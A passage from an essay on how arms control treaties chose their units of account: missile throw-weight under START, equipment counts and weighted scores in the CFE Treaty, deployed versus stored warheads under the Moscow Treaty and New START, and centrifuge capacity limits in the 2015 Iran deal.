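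The throw-weight ceiling mattered more for what the Soviet Union might do afterwards. Without it, the Soviet Union could have enlarged all its missiles except the SS-18 by the permitted 21 per cent, raising its total throw-weight from 3,450 tonnes to around 3,950 without adding launchers or warheads. The ceiling also limited downloaded missiles, which counted for fewer warheads but kept the throw-weight they had shown in earlier tests. A government that held many half-empty missiles in reserve for a breakout would therefore have used up its tonnage.

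The throw-weight ceiling did much less to equalize the two sides than the Pentagon had wanted in 1983. Both sides had the same limit, but it was about one and a half times the existing American total and nearly twice the 1,900-tonne goal Reagan had approved. At the 1990 American average of 288 kg per warhead, a US force of 4,900 missile warheads would have had about 1,400 tonnes of throw-weight, so the Soviet Union could still have had two and a half times as much. Neither side ended up close to the limit. Late in the treaty's life, Russia had about 2,300 tonnes and the United States about 1,700.

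The throw-weight figures for individual missiles were probably more useful than the total. The treaty used them to set the minimum warhead count for new types and to make it harder to pass off an old missile as a new one. Neither use required deciding how much throw-weight a superpower should have.

None of the ceilings protected American silos. Holmes had warned in 1989 that the United States would probably scrap so many ICBMs under START that SS-18 warheads per American silo would rise from about three to more than four, even with half the SS-18s gone. Rowny added that the newest SS-18s were so much more accurate that half the force could do as much damage as the whole force could before.

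## 1988–2023: Counting tanks and aircraft one by one in the CFE Treaty

Twenty-two states, the sixteen members of NATO and the six remaining members of the Warsaw Pact, signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in Paris on 19 November 1990. The treaty limited five kinds of equipment but not the number of soldiers. It counted every tank as one, whatever its age or quality, at a time when START's negotiators were writing hundreds of pages to capture the strength of each missile.

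The talks opened in Vienna in March 1989, a month after the failed negotiations on manpower ended there. In the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks*, an American official gave two reasons for counting equipment instead of manpower. Equipment was "easier to verify", and weaponry "captures and holds ground". A Senate report on the treaty, which the Federation of American Scientists publishes as *Inspections and Verification*, adds that NATO mainly wanted to prevent a Warsaw Pact attack at short notice, and so sought limits on the equipment such an attack would need.

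NATO also proposed troop limits that would have made the Soviet Union withdraw 405,000 troops from the rest of Europe and the United States 80,000, but the negotiators dropped the limits near the end. The signatories only promised not to increase their forces during further talks, which produced a separate agreement on national troop ceilings in 1992.

### The tank figures of 1988 and 1989

Before the talks began, each alliance published its own count of both sides. NATO's figures came out in November 1988, in the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Report Cites East Bloc Superiority* among other places, and the Pact's followed in January 1989:

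| Who counted | Warsaw Pact tanks | NATO tanks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO | 51,500 | 16,424 | 3.1 to 1 |
| International Institute for Strategic Studies | 53,000 | 22,200 | 2.4 to 1 |
| Warsaw Pact | 59,470 | 30,690 | 1.9 to 1 |

NATO left out weapons in storage because it said it could not count the Pact's. The Pact included light tanks, which NATO put in another category. For artillery, NATO counted guns of 100 millimetres calibre or more and found that the Pact led by 3 to 1. The Pact counted guns from 75 millimetres, and because NATO had many more guns between the two sizes, the lead shrank to 1.25 to 1. For aircraft, the choice of definition changed which side was ahead. NATO put the Pact ahead by 8,250 to 3,977, while the Pact put NATO ahead by 11,205 to 10,659, partly by leaving out its own interceptors, the fighters that defend a country against enemy aircraft. NATO replied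 that most interceptors could carry bombs and that Soviet pilots spent 5 to 10 per cent of their training on ground attack.

These gaps were at least as large as the one that had blocked the manpower talks, but this time they did little to hold up negotiations. The Pact now claimed more tanks than NATO thought it had. Under a ceiling of 20,000, it would have had to cut 31,500 tanks by NATO's estimate and 39,470 by its own figure, so NATO had no reason to fear that the Pact was hiding tanks to escape a cut. Neither side insisted on settling the figures first. Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, said that "figures should not become an obstacle to politics", according to the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data*. By late May 1989 the Pact had accepted overall ceilings close to NATO's for tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery.

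### Ceilings and definitions

The treaty set equal ceilings for two "groups of states", a phrase that avoided naming the alliances because France disliked a deal between blocs. A Congressional Budget Office update, printed with Woolsey's *CFE Treaty Called "Some Reasonable and Decent Fences"*, the closing statement of the chief American negotiator, gives the cuts that followed from each side's declared holdings:

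| | Ceiling for each group | Warsaw Pact cut | NATO cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 13,191 | 3,615 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 12,949 | none |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 6,953 | 118 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 1,572 | none |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | none | none |

No single country could hold more than about two thirds of its group's ground weapons, so the Soviet Union could not take over the allowances of its former allies. Lower ceilings applied in zones nested around the centre of Europe. In the innermost zone, which ran from the Netherlands to Poland and Hungary, each group could have up to 7,500 tanks in active units.

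The treaty text hosted by the Federation of American Scientists describes a battle tank as a well-protected vehicle with heavy firepower, then gives tests that an inspector can apply. The vehicle must run on tracks, weigh at least 16.5 metric tonnes unladen, and have a gun of at least 75 millimeters calibre that can turn in a full circle. New wheeled vehicles that met the other tests would count too. The American M-47, a tank of the early 1950s, and the M1A1, the newest American tank when the talks began, both pass every test, so each counted as one tank under the ceiling.

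The drafters had to specify what a tank carries when it is weighed, as the naval treaties had done for ships. Unladen weight excludes fuel, ammunition, the crew and removable reactive armour (boxes of explosive that disrupt an incoming missile). The definitions also settled most of the quarrels of 1989. Artillery counted from a calibre of 100 millimetres, as NATO wanted. Lighter vehicles with a tank's gun became "heavy armament combat vehicles", which counted as armoured combat vehicles and had a sublimit of 1,500. Interceptors counted as combat aircraft. Equipment in storage also counted, although up to 3,500 of each group's tanks had to be kept there rather than in active units.

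The treaty did not count all equipment. A government could leave out weapons still in the factory, in museums or awaiting export, and internal security forces could keep armoured personnel carriers, though not tanks, outside the ceilings. The Soviet Union tried to widen these exceptions by declaring that three of its army divisions belonged to the navy, which would have removed about 3,500 tanks, armoured vehicles and guns from the count. No other party accepted this, and American officials refused to send the treaty to the Senate until the dispute was settled.

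Location also determined what counted, since the treaty covered only the area between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. At the signing, the Pact declared about 33,200 tanks there, some 26,000 fewer than it had published 22 months earlier. Its members had announced voluntary cuts of 12,300, and East Germany's tanks had passed to a united Germany inside NATO. But the Soviet Union had also moved large numbers of weapons east of the Urals, where they no longer counted. American intelligence lost track of them, and some NATO officials suspected that the Soviet declaration was short by as many as 40,000 weapons of all kinds. Three months later, the suspected shortfall had shrunk to less than 2,000 or 3,000.

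### Scoring weapons instead of counting them

Military planners had long thought that simple counts were misleading. A Soviet military text that the CIA (1976) distributed in English describes a hypothetical force that leads by 2 to 1 in tanks, trails by 1 to 3 in heavy artillery, and is slightly behind in divisions and men. The text concludes that nobody can tell which side is stronger without further calculation.

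The US Army's answer was a weighted index, developed in the early 1970s and known by its initials as WEI/WUV (pronounced "wee-wuv"). Lussier (1988), in *U.S. Ground Forces and the Conventional Balance in Europe*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, explains how it worked. Analysts first compared each weapon with others of its kind for firepower, mobility and ability to survive. The M60A1, an older American tank, was the standard, with an effectiveness index of 1.00. The improved M60A3 scored 1.11 and the M1A1 scored 1.34. The Army then pooled the opinions of military experts to give each category a weight. For defence in Europe, a tank had a weight of 94, an infantry fighting vehicle (an armoured troop carrier with a cannon) 71, and a rifle 3.7. The score of a division was the sum over all its weapons:

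score = number × effectiveness index × category weight

Dividing this score by 130,458, the score of a standard US armoured division, converted it to "armored division equivalents". Lussier's sample division scored 122,305, or 0.94 of an equivalent.

Suppose that two small forces have 400 armoured vehicles each. East has more tanks, all as good as the M60A1. West has fewer but newer tanks, and more fighting vehicles:

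| | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 300, index 1.00 | 200, index 1.34 |
| Fighting vehicles | 100, index 1.00 | 200, index 1.00 |
| Score for tanks | 28,200 | 25,192 |
| Score for fighting vehicles | 7,100 | 14,200 |
| Total score | 35,300 | 39,392 |

West leads by 1.1 to 1 in score, although East has 1.5 times as many tanks. West's lead depends heavily on the weight of 71 that the Army gave fighting vehicles. If the Army had given them a weight of 30, as it did ordinary armoured personnel carriers, East would have scored 31,200 and West 31,192.

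### How the scores changed the balance

The scores usually reduced the Pact's lead without removing it. *Budgetary and Military Effects of a Treaty Limiting Conventional Forces in Europe* (Lussier, 1990) updated the comparison during the negotiations. The CIA's earlier comparison, *NATO-Warsaw Pact Force Ratios in Central Europe* (1977), is unusual because the agency had obtained a secret Soviet document with the Soviet Union's own scores.

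| Comparison | Pact lead by count | Pact lead by score |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1977: divisions in Central Europe | 56 to 25, or 2.24 to 1 | 1.92 to 1 (American values), 1.86 to 1 (Soviet values) |
| Lussier, 1988: divisions available for Central Europe | 121 to 72, or 1.7 to 1 | 75 to 49 equivalents, or 1.5 to 1 |
| Lussier, 1990: tanks from the Atlantic to the Urals, scores for Central Europe only | 59,800 to 23,000, or 2.6 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |

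The close match between American and Soviet results in 1977 suggests that two rivals might have been able to agree on an index, although they valued individual units differently. American analysts thought a Soviet tank division was worth 0.64 of a US armoured division, while the Soviet values put it at 0.85 on the same scale. The Soviet values were also higher for NATO's divisions, so the differences nearly cancelled out in the totals. They would not have cancelled out as neatly in a treaty, because withdrawing a Soviet tank division would have earned a third more credit by the Soviet values than by the American ones. Both sets of values were also secret working tools. If the governments had used them to bargain, each would have had the same reason to overstate the value of the other's weapons that the Americans and British had when they argued over the cruiser yardstick in 1929.

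Scores also enlarged NATO's lead in the air. Ten days after both sides began to mobilize, NATO would have had 1.1 times as many aircraft in Central Europe as the Pact. Scoring the aircraft with a similar index raised the ratio to 1.5, and leaving out the Pact's interceptors, which were assumed to stay at home, raised it to 1.9.

Lussier acknowledged that the ground scores ignored terrain, strategy, leadership and morale, and also the supplies and repair services on which NATO spent more than the Pact. Nobody knew how to score training. She asked whether an American reservist, who trained every year, was worth 2.0 Soviet reservists or 1.5. The method also assumed that the thousandth tank added as much as the first, so a planner who took it literally would fill a division with whatever scored highest for its price. In her sample division, 2,000 rifles and 295 machine guns outscored all 93 pieces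 of heavy artillery.

Even a perfect score would not have predicted who would win. Under military doctrine, an attacker needed at least 3 to 1 at the point of attack, but experts' estimates of the overall ratio that would make this possible ranged from 1.2 to 2.0. The Pact's 1.5 to 1 fell in the middle of that range. Assumptions about timing and allies mattered more than the scoring. The ratio never rose above 1.3 if NATO mobilized at once and Poland and Czechoslovakia stayed out, but it briefly passed 3.7 if NATO hesitated for a week and France stayed out.

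GAO, Congress's audit office, thought scientific understanding of how well conventional forces fight was in "a relatively primitive state". According to The Dupuy Institute's *How Does the U.S. Army Calculate Combat Power?* (2017), the Defense Department widely adopted the Army's scores, then gradually abandoned them because they were so subjective.

### Why the negotiators counted

An index that one army's experts could not defend for long would have been a poor basis for a treaty among 22 governments. The governments would have had to agree on a value for every model of tank, gun and aircraft in Europe, and renegotiate that value whenever one of them improved a weapon, for example by fitting a better gunsight. The CFE negotiators still had to list the existing models, but only to assign each one to a category.

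Counts also suited inspectors, who can see that a vehicle is a tank but not how well its crew shoots. Each state had to accept inspections equal in number to 20 per cent of its declared units and sites in the treaty's first 120 days, 10 per cent in each of the three years of reductions, 20 per cent in a final 120-day check, and 15 per cent a year after that. Inspectors could also ask to inspect undeclared places, though the host could refuse.

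Destruction had to be equally easy to check. The rules for cutting up a tank specified where to cut the gun, its mounting and the hull. Most countries used torches, but Poland flattened its tanks with an eight-ton wrecking ball. By the late 1990s the parties had destroyed some 50,000 pieces of equipment and carried out about 2,700 inspections.

### Newer tanks for old

A ceiling that ignores quality gives each government a reason to scrap its worst equipment first. NATO did this across the whole alliance, in a programme that officials called "cascading". Countries with too many modern weapons gave some to allies with older ones, and the allies took on the duty to destroy an equivalent number. The Federation of American Scientists' history of the inspections gives the final quantities:

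| Donor | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,994 | 636 | 180 |
| Germany | 287 | 437 | 131 |
| Netherlands | 169 | 104 | 171 |
| Italy | 0 | 97 | 0 |
| Total | 2,450 | 1,274 | 482 |

Turkey received 1,017 of the tanks and Greece 840, so three quarters went to two allies who distrusted each other. When a British peer asked in 1993 what limited these transfers, the government answered that they had to fit within the CFE ceilings (UK Parliament, 1993). The ceilings did not account for the tanks' quality. The United States paid contractors to destroy 639 tanks, all M-47s.

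On the Army's scale, an ally that replaced 1,000 M60A1s with 1,000 M60A3s would have gained 11 per cent in tank strength without changing its count. The United States could meet its whole obligation from the reserve stocks it kept in Europe to replace wartime losses, without giving up any fighting units.

These gains were small compared with the reductions on the other side. To offset a cut from 59,470 tanks to 20,000, the Pact would have needed its remaining tanks to be three times as good on average, and the Army rated even the M1A1 only 34 per cent above the M60A1. Lussier's 1990 paper used the scores to test the effect and found that NATO's proposal for equal numbers would reduce the Pact's 1.6-to-1 lead on the ground to roughly nothing, even if all the Pact's members fought together. A simple count therefore achieved most of what a scored ceiling would have, because the danger NATO feared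 came mainly from the number of Soviet weapons. It would have worked less well between two forces of similar size and very different quality.

It is harder to say how much of this the treaty achieved by itself. *CFE Treaty*, an encyclopedia article, calls the steep cut in Soviet forces the treaty's most pronounced effect, but adds that the cut would have been inconceivable if the Cold War had not been nearly over. The Soviet Union had announced large cuts before the talks opened, and by the signing Hungary and Czechoslovakia had asked its troops to leave. After the treaty took effect, the budget office expected NATO's ground forces to outscore those of the Soviet Union alone by 1.7 to 1. The collapse of the Pact contributed as much to that ratio as the ceilings did.

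### The treaty after the Cold War

The ceilings soon stopped constraining NATO. When Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined the alliance in 1999, its members were allowed 22,664 tanks and owned 16,540, according to the Arms Control Association's *Endgame*. The treaty's two groups of states no longer matched the alliances, so the parties signed a revised treaty that year with a ceiling for each country, but it never came into force.

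Russia suspended its participation on 12 December 2007 and stopped supplying data on its forces (UK government, *Vehicle & Aircraft Holdings*, 2016). It withdrew in November 2023, during its war against Ukraine. Other NATO members then stopped carrying out the treaty, and Türkiye followed in April 2024, according to the Turkish research institute SETA (2024). No one has formally ended the treaty, but it no longer limits the forces it was written to cover.

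## 1991–2026: Deployed and stored weapons in nuclear treaties

The CFE Treaty counted tanks in storage as well as tanks in service, but nuclear treaties limited only deployed weapons, meaning those on or in a launcher or assigned to a bomber. Each side could keep as many warheads in storage as it liked. Stored warheads are even harder to count than those on missiles, because one fits on a truck and may sit in a guarded bunker for years. A stored warhead also poses no threat until it is mounted on a missile or loaded onto an aircraft, so a limit on launchers indirectly limits how many stored warheads a country can use at once.

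That reasoning is weakest for mobile launchers, which can fire, drive off and take another missile. Negotiators thought that reloading one might take less than four hours, according to *Does "New START" Fumble Reloads and Rail-Mobile ICBMs?* (Ford, 2010), a critique of a later treaty. START I therefore capped spare missiles for mobile launchers at 250, including at most 125 for launchers on railway wagons. It set no overall ceiling on spare missiles for silos or submarines, or on stored warheads.

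### The plan for START III

START II, signed in 1993, would have lowered the ceiling to between 3,000 and 3,500 warheads, but it never came into force. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Strategic Arms Control* (1997), one Russian complaint was that the two sides would have unequal "reconstitution potential", or ability to rebuild their forces. The United States could meet much of its obligation by taking warheads off missiles it kept. START I had sometimes required a side to destroy the platforms that had held the removed warheads, but START II did not, at American insistence.

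The Russian Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies estimated in *Nuclear Arms Reduction* that, under a future ceiling of 1,500 deployed warheads, the United States might keep room to add another 3,300 to 4,100. About half of that room was on B-1B bombers, which the United States had assigned to non-nuclear missions.

Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin responded to such worries at Helsinki in March 1997. Their *Russia-United States Joint Statement on Parameters on Future Reduction in Nuclear Forces* (1997), printed in the Public Papers of the Presidents, sets out a plan for START III, with a ceiling of 2,000 to 2,500 strategic warheads by the end of 2007. The treaty would also have included measures on the "transparency" of warhead inventories and the destruction of warheads, to prevent either side from rapidly adding them back. Experts would have discussed shorter-range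 weapons separately. The negotiations never began because they depended on START II entering into force, which it never did.

### "Operationally deployed" warheads

In November 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would cut its "operationally deployed" strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200. Woolf (2001) pointed out in *Arms Control and Strategic Nuclear Weapons* that the resulting force might be about the size that START III would have allowed, even though the START III figure was higher, because the START rules also counted weapons that were not operationally deployed.

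Russia wanted a treaty with START-style counting rules. By some accounts, it wanted to count every missile and bomber at the most warheads it could carry, so that a government could lower its total only by destroying some of them. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control* explains why the United States refused. The navy was converting four Trident submarines, with room for nearly 800 warheads, to carry conventional weapons, and expected two more to be in overhaul at any time. The air force wanted its bombers to be able to carry both nuclear and conventional weapons. Counting all the warheads that these submarines and bombers could carry would have brought the American total to nearly 4,000.

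Russia gave way, and Bush and Vladimir Putin signed the Moscow Treaty in May 2002. It limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 warheads without defining which warheads counted. The United States counted bomber weapons stored at bomber bases, while Russia did not count stored bomber weapons. According to Kristensen, the United States then lowered its count by moving large numbers of bombs and cruise missiles from bomber bases to central storage sites, without destroying any of them.

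The treaty set 31 December 2012 as the deadline for reaching its ceiling, the same day it would expire. It had no inspections of its own and relied on those of START I. Those inspections could confirm that a missile carried no more warheads than the number attributed to it, but not necessarily how many it actually carried. A senior Russian general said after the signing that a joint commission could still discuss what to do with stored warheads. The United States disagreed, and the discussions never took place.

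### New START's three numbers

New START, which Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in April 2010, defined what it counted. Its limits took effect in February 2018:

| Limit | What counts towards it |
|---|---|
| 1,550 | Warheads on deployed missiles, plus one for each deployed heavy bomber |
| 700 | Deployed ICBMs, submarine missiles and heavy bombers |
| 800 | Missile launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or nondeployed |

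For missiles, New START replaced START I's attributed warhead numbers with the number of reentry vehicles actually on board. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, each side gave the other a list of the warheads on every deployed missile. Up to ten times a year, inspectors could visit a base at short notice, choose a missile and count its warheads. The hosts could cover the reentry vehicles to hide their design, but inspectors had to be able to see how many there were.

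Ten inspections a year could check only a small sample of several hundred missiles. Suppose a government secretly put extra warheads on one missile in ten. If inspectors chose ten missiles at random, their chance of finding at least one of the overloaded ones would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If only one missile in a hundred were overloaded, the chance would be about 10 per cent. The inspections were therefore much better at deterring large violations than at finding small ones.

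The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead instead of counting its actual weapons. American negotiators wanted to count the real number, but Russia would not let inspectors into the storage bunkers at its bomber bases. Kristensen calculated in 2010 that this rule lowered the American total from about 2,100 to 1,650 and the Russian total from about 2,600 to 1,740. The United States was thus only about 100 warheads above the new ceiling before it had made any cuts. Either side could also use the room this freed under the ceiling to put more warheads on missiles, which arrive much faster than bombers.

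The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation was less concerned, since bombers normally carried no nuclear weapons and counting one per aircraft was, if anything, an overcount. It added that commanders can recall bombers but not missiles. This is a good reason to treat bomber weapons as less dangerous, but it does not explain why a base with 22 bombers and hundreds of bombs in its bunkers should count as having 22 weapons.

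### One silo through the count

START I counted every launcher in service as if it contained a missile, which led to some odd results. After the United States retired the MX missile, the empty MX silos still counted as deployed launchers. So did 96 tubes on the four converted Trident submarines, even though those tubes could no longer hold a ballistic missile. Of two identical missiles in the same storage bunker, one could count as "deployed" and the other not, depending on how many tubes the country's submarines had.

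New START counted a launcher as deployed only when it contained a missile. Suppose a Minuteman III with three warheads sits in a silo. A crew removes it for repair, later puts it back with one warhead, and finally destroys the silo:

| Stage | Towards 1,550 | Towards 700 | Towards 800 | Warheads under START I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile in silo with three warheads | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Missile away, silo empty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
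| Missile back with one warhead | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Silo destroyed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

START I barred Minuteman IIIs with different attributed warhead numbers from being at the same base, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. Its count could therefore have fallen at the third stage only if the United States had lowered the number for every Minuteman III at the base. New START allowed the number to differ from missile to missile.

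The treaty needed the 800 limit because of this flexibility. With only the first two ceilings, a country could have kept hundreds of empty silos and loaded them all in a crisis. Under the third, a country with 700 deployed missiles and bombers could have at most 100 more launchers and bombers in reserve, including those under repair or used for tests.

While the missile was away for repair, it did not count towards any ceiling. Ford objected that each side could therefore own unlimited spare missiles, each carrying as many warheads as would fit. He worried most about Russian mobile launchers, which reload vehicles could follow. The treaty tried to prevent this with rules other than ceilings. It banned systems for rapid reloading, required both sides to keep spare missiles at declared sites away from the deployed force, and gave every missile a unique identifier so that the other side could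 track it.

The cap on launchers also addresses much of Ford's objection, because spare missiles without launchers cannot add to a first attack. They could still be used in a second attack, which the treaty guarded against only through the reloading ban and the storage rules.

Ford found another possible gap in the treaty, which defined a mobile launcher as self-propelled. A launcher on a railway wagon needs a locomotive, so Ford thought it might not count. When the Senate approved the treaty in December 2010, it attached an American understanding that such launchers would count.

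### Returning warheads to missiles

Uploading means putting stored warheads into empty places on missiles, or loading them onto bombers. The warhead count rises, but the number of missiles and bombers stays the same. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, which it published when New START expired, compares what each side's missiles are thought to carry with the most they could carry. For bombers, it estimates how many weapons are available:

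| Possible additional warheads | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | up to 400 | about 400 |
| Submarine missiles | 800 to 900 | 200 to 300 |
| Bombers | up to 800 | hundreds |

The American submarine figure assumes eight warheads on every missile instead of the present average of four or five. The Federation thinks 400 to 500 more warheads is realistic, because a submarine with only fully loaded missiles could not fire a small number of warheads. Each submarine would also have to return to port for loading, so loading them all would take many months. Adding warheads to the ICBMs would take longer and compete for workers with the ICBM replacement programme. Crews could load the bombers within days or weeks, although this would make accidents and theft more likely.

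By these figures, the United States has about twice as much room for extra warheads on its missiles as Russia. But Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, told the Senate in February 2026 that Russia might add them faster (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Such estimates can also change a great deal over the life of a treaty. In 2010, Kristensen expected Russia to have almost no spare room because its missiles were already nearly full.

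### A ceiling on every warhead

New START's warhead limit covered well under half of either country's arsenal. In *The 700 Club*, an article on Arms Control Wonk, Lewis (2026) gives total stockpiles of 3,748 warheads for the United States in 2023 and about 4,600 for Russia. The warheads outside the limit are mostly either stored warheads for long-range missiles and bombers or tactical weapons, which have shorter ranges and are meant for use on or near a battlefield.

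A single ceiling on all warheads would include all of these. Moving a warhead between a missile and a bunker would not change the count, and bombers would no longer need a special rule. Each government has asked for a broader count when it was more worried about the weapons that the narrower one left out. In 2002 Russia wanted to eliminate stored warheads, and the United States refused. In 2020 the first Trump administration offered a short extension of New START in return for a freeze on warheads and new verification measures, and Russia refused.

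The main difficulty is verification. According to the Russian institute's paper, inspectors can watch workers cut up a missile, but a nuclear warhead can't safely be cut up, so workers take it apart in stages. An inspector close enough to be sure of what they were dismantling would learn secrets about its design, such as the weight and shape of its nuclear parts. The same factories also build warheads, so weapons of one type may arrive for dismantling while others of that type leave for military units.

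Even a freeze would need an agreed starting number. If the estimate of 4,600 Russian warheads were wrong by 10 per cent, it would be off by 460, almost a third of New START's ceiling. NATO had faced the same problem with Warsaw Pact soldiers, and warheads in closed bunkers would be harder for inspectors to count than troops in barracks.

Defenders of counting only deployed weapons can reply that only those weapons matter in a crisis. A leader deciding whether to strike first, or fearing that the other side will, has to consider what can be launched that day. A warhead that would take months to load onto a submarine does not affect that decision, and the other side would probably notice the submarines returning to port. This argument is persuasive for missiles in a sudden crisis, but less so for bombers or for a confrontation that lasts half a year. Military planners also look years ahead,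 and the Russians who objected to START II were worried about what the United States could do if relations broke down.

### After 5 February 2026

Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023 and stopped sharing data. Inspections had already stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. The United States used satellites and its other national means of monitoring to conclude that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit at times in 2024. *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States was highly confident there had been no large violation. Remote monitoring could apparently rule out a large excess, but could not determine whether there had been a small one.

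In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's main limits for another year, without verification. The United States never formally answered, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia says it will stay within the limits for as long as the United States does. President Trump called for a "modernized" treaty, and his under-secretary for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, said that American diplomacy would take "all Russian nuclear weapons" into account and address China's growing stockpile. DiNanno called Russia's lead in tactical weapons an "intolerable disadvantage" for the United States. China replied that it would not join disarmament negotiations at this stage and that the two larger nuclear powers should cut their arsenals first.

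Whether China looks like an equal depends on the unit. Lewis compares the three forces by deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and also gives their total stockpiles:

| | Deployed missiles and heavy bombers | All warheads |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 659 | 3,748 |
| Russia | 540 | about 4,600 |
| China | about 492 | more than 600 |

The United States leads China by only 1.3 to 1 in delivery vehicles but by about 6 to 1 in warheads. An equal ceiling on all warheads would therefore require either huge American and Russian cuts or a limit high enough to let China expand its arsenal several times over.

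Lewis proposes that the United States, Russia and China each pledge to keep no more than 700 deployed delivery vehicles, the limit set by New START. None of them would have to scrap anything, and the vehicles could be counted by satellite. The distinction between deployed and nondeployed would still cause trouble, since China appears to have about 150 empty launchers, mostly silos, and an observer may not know when it fills them. Even if all of them held missiles, China would have only about 642 delivery vehicles. The larger weakness, which Lewis acknowledges, is that the pledge would not limit warheads, so all three countries could load more of them onto their existing delivery vehicles.

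Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) noted that they gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), Trump had told Fox News that morning that China was willing to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons. That would be more than half the American stockpile. Xi's published remarks did not repeat China's usual demand that the others make deep cuts before it negotiates.

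Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, suggests in its *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the three countries, along with Britain and France, freeze their nuclear forces, especially long-range missiles and bombers, and promise not to upload more warheads onto existing ones. Checking that promise would again require inspectors. As of December 2026, no negotiations on any of these proposals had begun.

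## 2013–2026: Centrifuges, enrichment capacity and stockpiles in the Iran deal

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited centrifuges, since Iran had no warheads to limit. Centrifuges can make either fuel for power stations or material for bombs, just as the same computing chips can train many kinds of AI model. The negotiators therefore needed a unit for the capacity to produce a weapon.

Iran negotiated with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix C* reprints their interim agreement of November 2013, which aimed at a "mutually defined enrichment programme with practical limits". The final deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, followed in July 2015 and took effect on 16 January 2016. Iran accepted limits in return for sanctions relief. Because the other parties accepted no limits on their own programmes, the negotiators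 did not have to decide what would make two sides equal.

### Machines, enrichment level and stockpile

Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that most reactors and uranium bombs depend on. Centrifuges enrich uranium by raising that share. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), fuel for power reactors typically contains less than 5 per cent uranium-235, and weapons material about 90 per cent.

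The main ceilings appear in EEAS's *Annex I*, the technical part of the deal as the European Union's diplomatic service publishes it:

| What the deal limited | Ceiling | Duration | Due to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 of the first-generation type, the IR-1 | 10 years | January 2026 |
| Level of enrichment | 3.67 per cent | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg of uranium gas at up to 3.67 per cent, or the equivalent in other forms | 15 years | January 2031 |

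Iran kept another 1,044 IR-1s at Fordow, an underground site, but promised not to enrich uranium there for 15 years. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that Iran removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, two thirds of its total, and eliminated 98 per cent of its uranium stockpile.

The removed machines went into storage at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, monitored them continuously. Like New START's spare missiles, they did not count towards the ceiling. Iran could take an IR-1 out of storage only to replace a broken one, and the IAEA had to confirm the breakage first.

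Iran had to dilute any enriched uranium above the stockpile limit to the natural level or sell it abroad in exchange for natural uranium. Finished fuel from Russia for Russian-supplied reactors did not count toward the limit. Fuel made in Iran would be exempt only if a technical group agreed that nobody could readily turn it back into gas for further enrichment.

### Why a count of machines was not enough

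Separative work measures the effort of enriching uranium, which means dividing it into a part with more uranium-235 and a part with less. Analysts rate a centrifuge by how many separative work units (SWU) it can do in a year.

*Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (Institute for Science and International Security, 2016) gives the output of an IR-1 as roughly one unit of enrichment work a year. In 2015 the Washington Institute, a think tank, rated the newer IR-2m at five. Iran already had about 1,000 IR-2ms, which at that rating could do 5,000 units a year, almost as much as all 5,060 permitted IR-1s. If the deal had capped only the number of machines, Iran could have replaced every IR-1 with an IR-2m and raised its capacity to 25,300 units a year without exceeding the ceiling. The Soviet Union did something similar in the 1970s when it put larger missiles in the silos that SALT I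 counted.

The deal prevented this by naming the permitted type. But a ceiling on IR-1s would lose much of its value if Iran spent the decade developing better models and had thousands ready when it expired. Annex I therefore restricted research too. For ten years Iran could test only four newer types with uranium, and it could not accumulate the enriched uranium. It could run one IR-5 and a group of up to ten IR-4s, but it could test groups of up to 30 IR-6s or IR-8s only in the last eighteen months of the decade. Engineers could design new types on a computer, but they needed approval from a commission of the deal's parties before building a prototype.

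### An exchange rate between centrifuges

For the three years after the first decade, the parties stopped relying on a fixed number of one type. Iran's long-term plan, which the parties negotiated but did not publish, let it install 2,500 to 3,500 IR-2ms or IR-4s by the end of year 13. The exact number depended on performance data that the IAEA would collect. The Institute for Science and International Security, which saw the plan after the Associated Press obtained it in 2016, printed the rule. It gives these results:

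| Measured work per machine, SWU a year | Machines allowed | Total work, SWU a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 3,500 | 10,500 |
| 3.6 | 3,500 | 12,600 |
| 4.2 | about 3,000 | about 12,500 |
| 5.0 | 2,500 | 12,500 |
| 6.0 | 2,500 | 15,000 |

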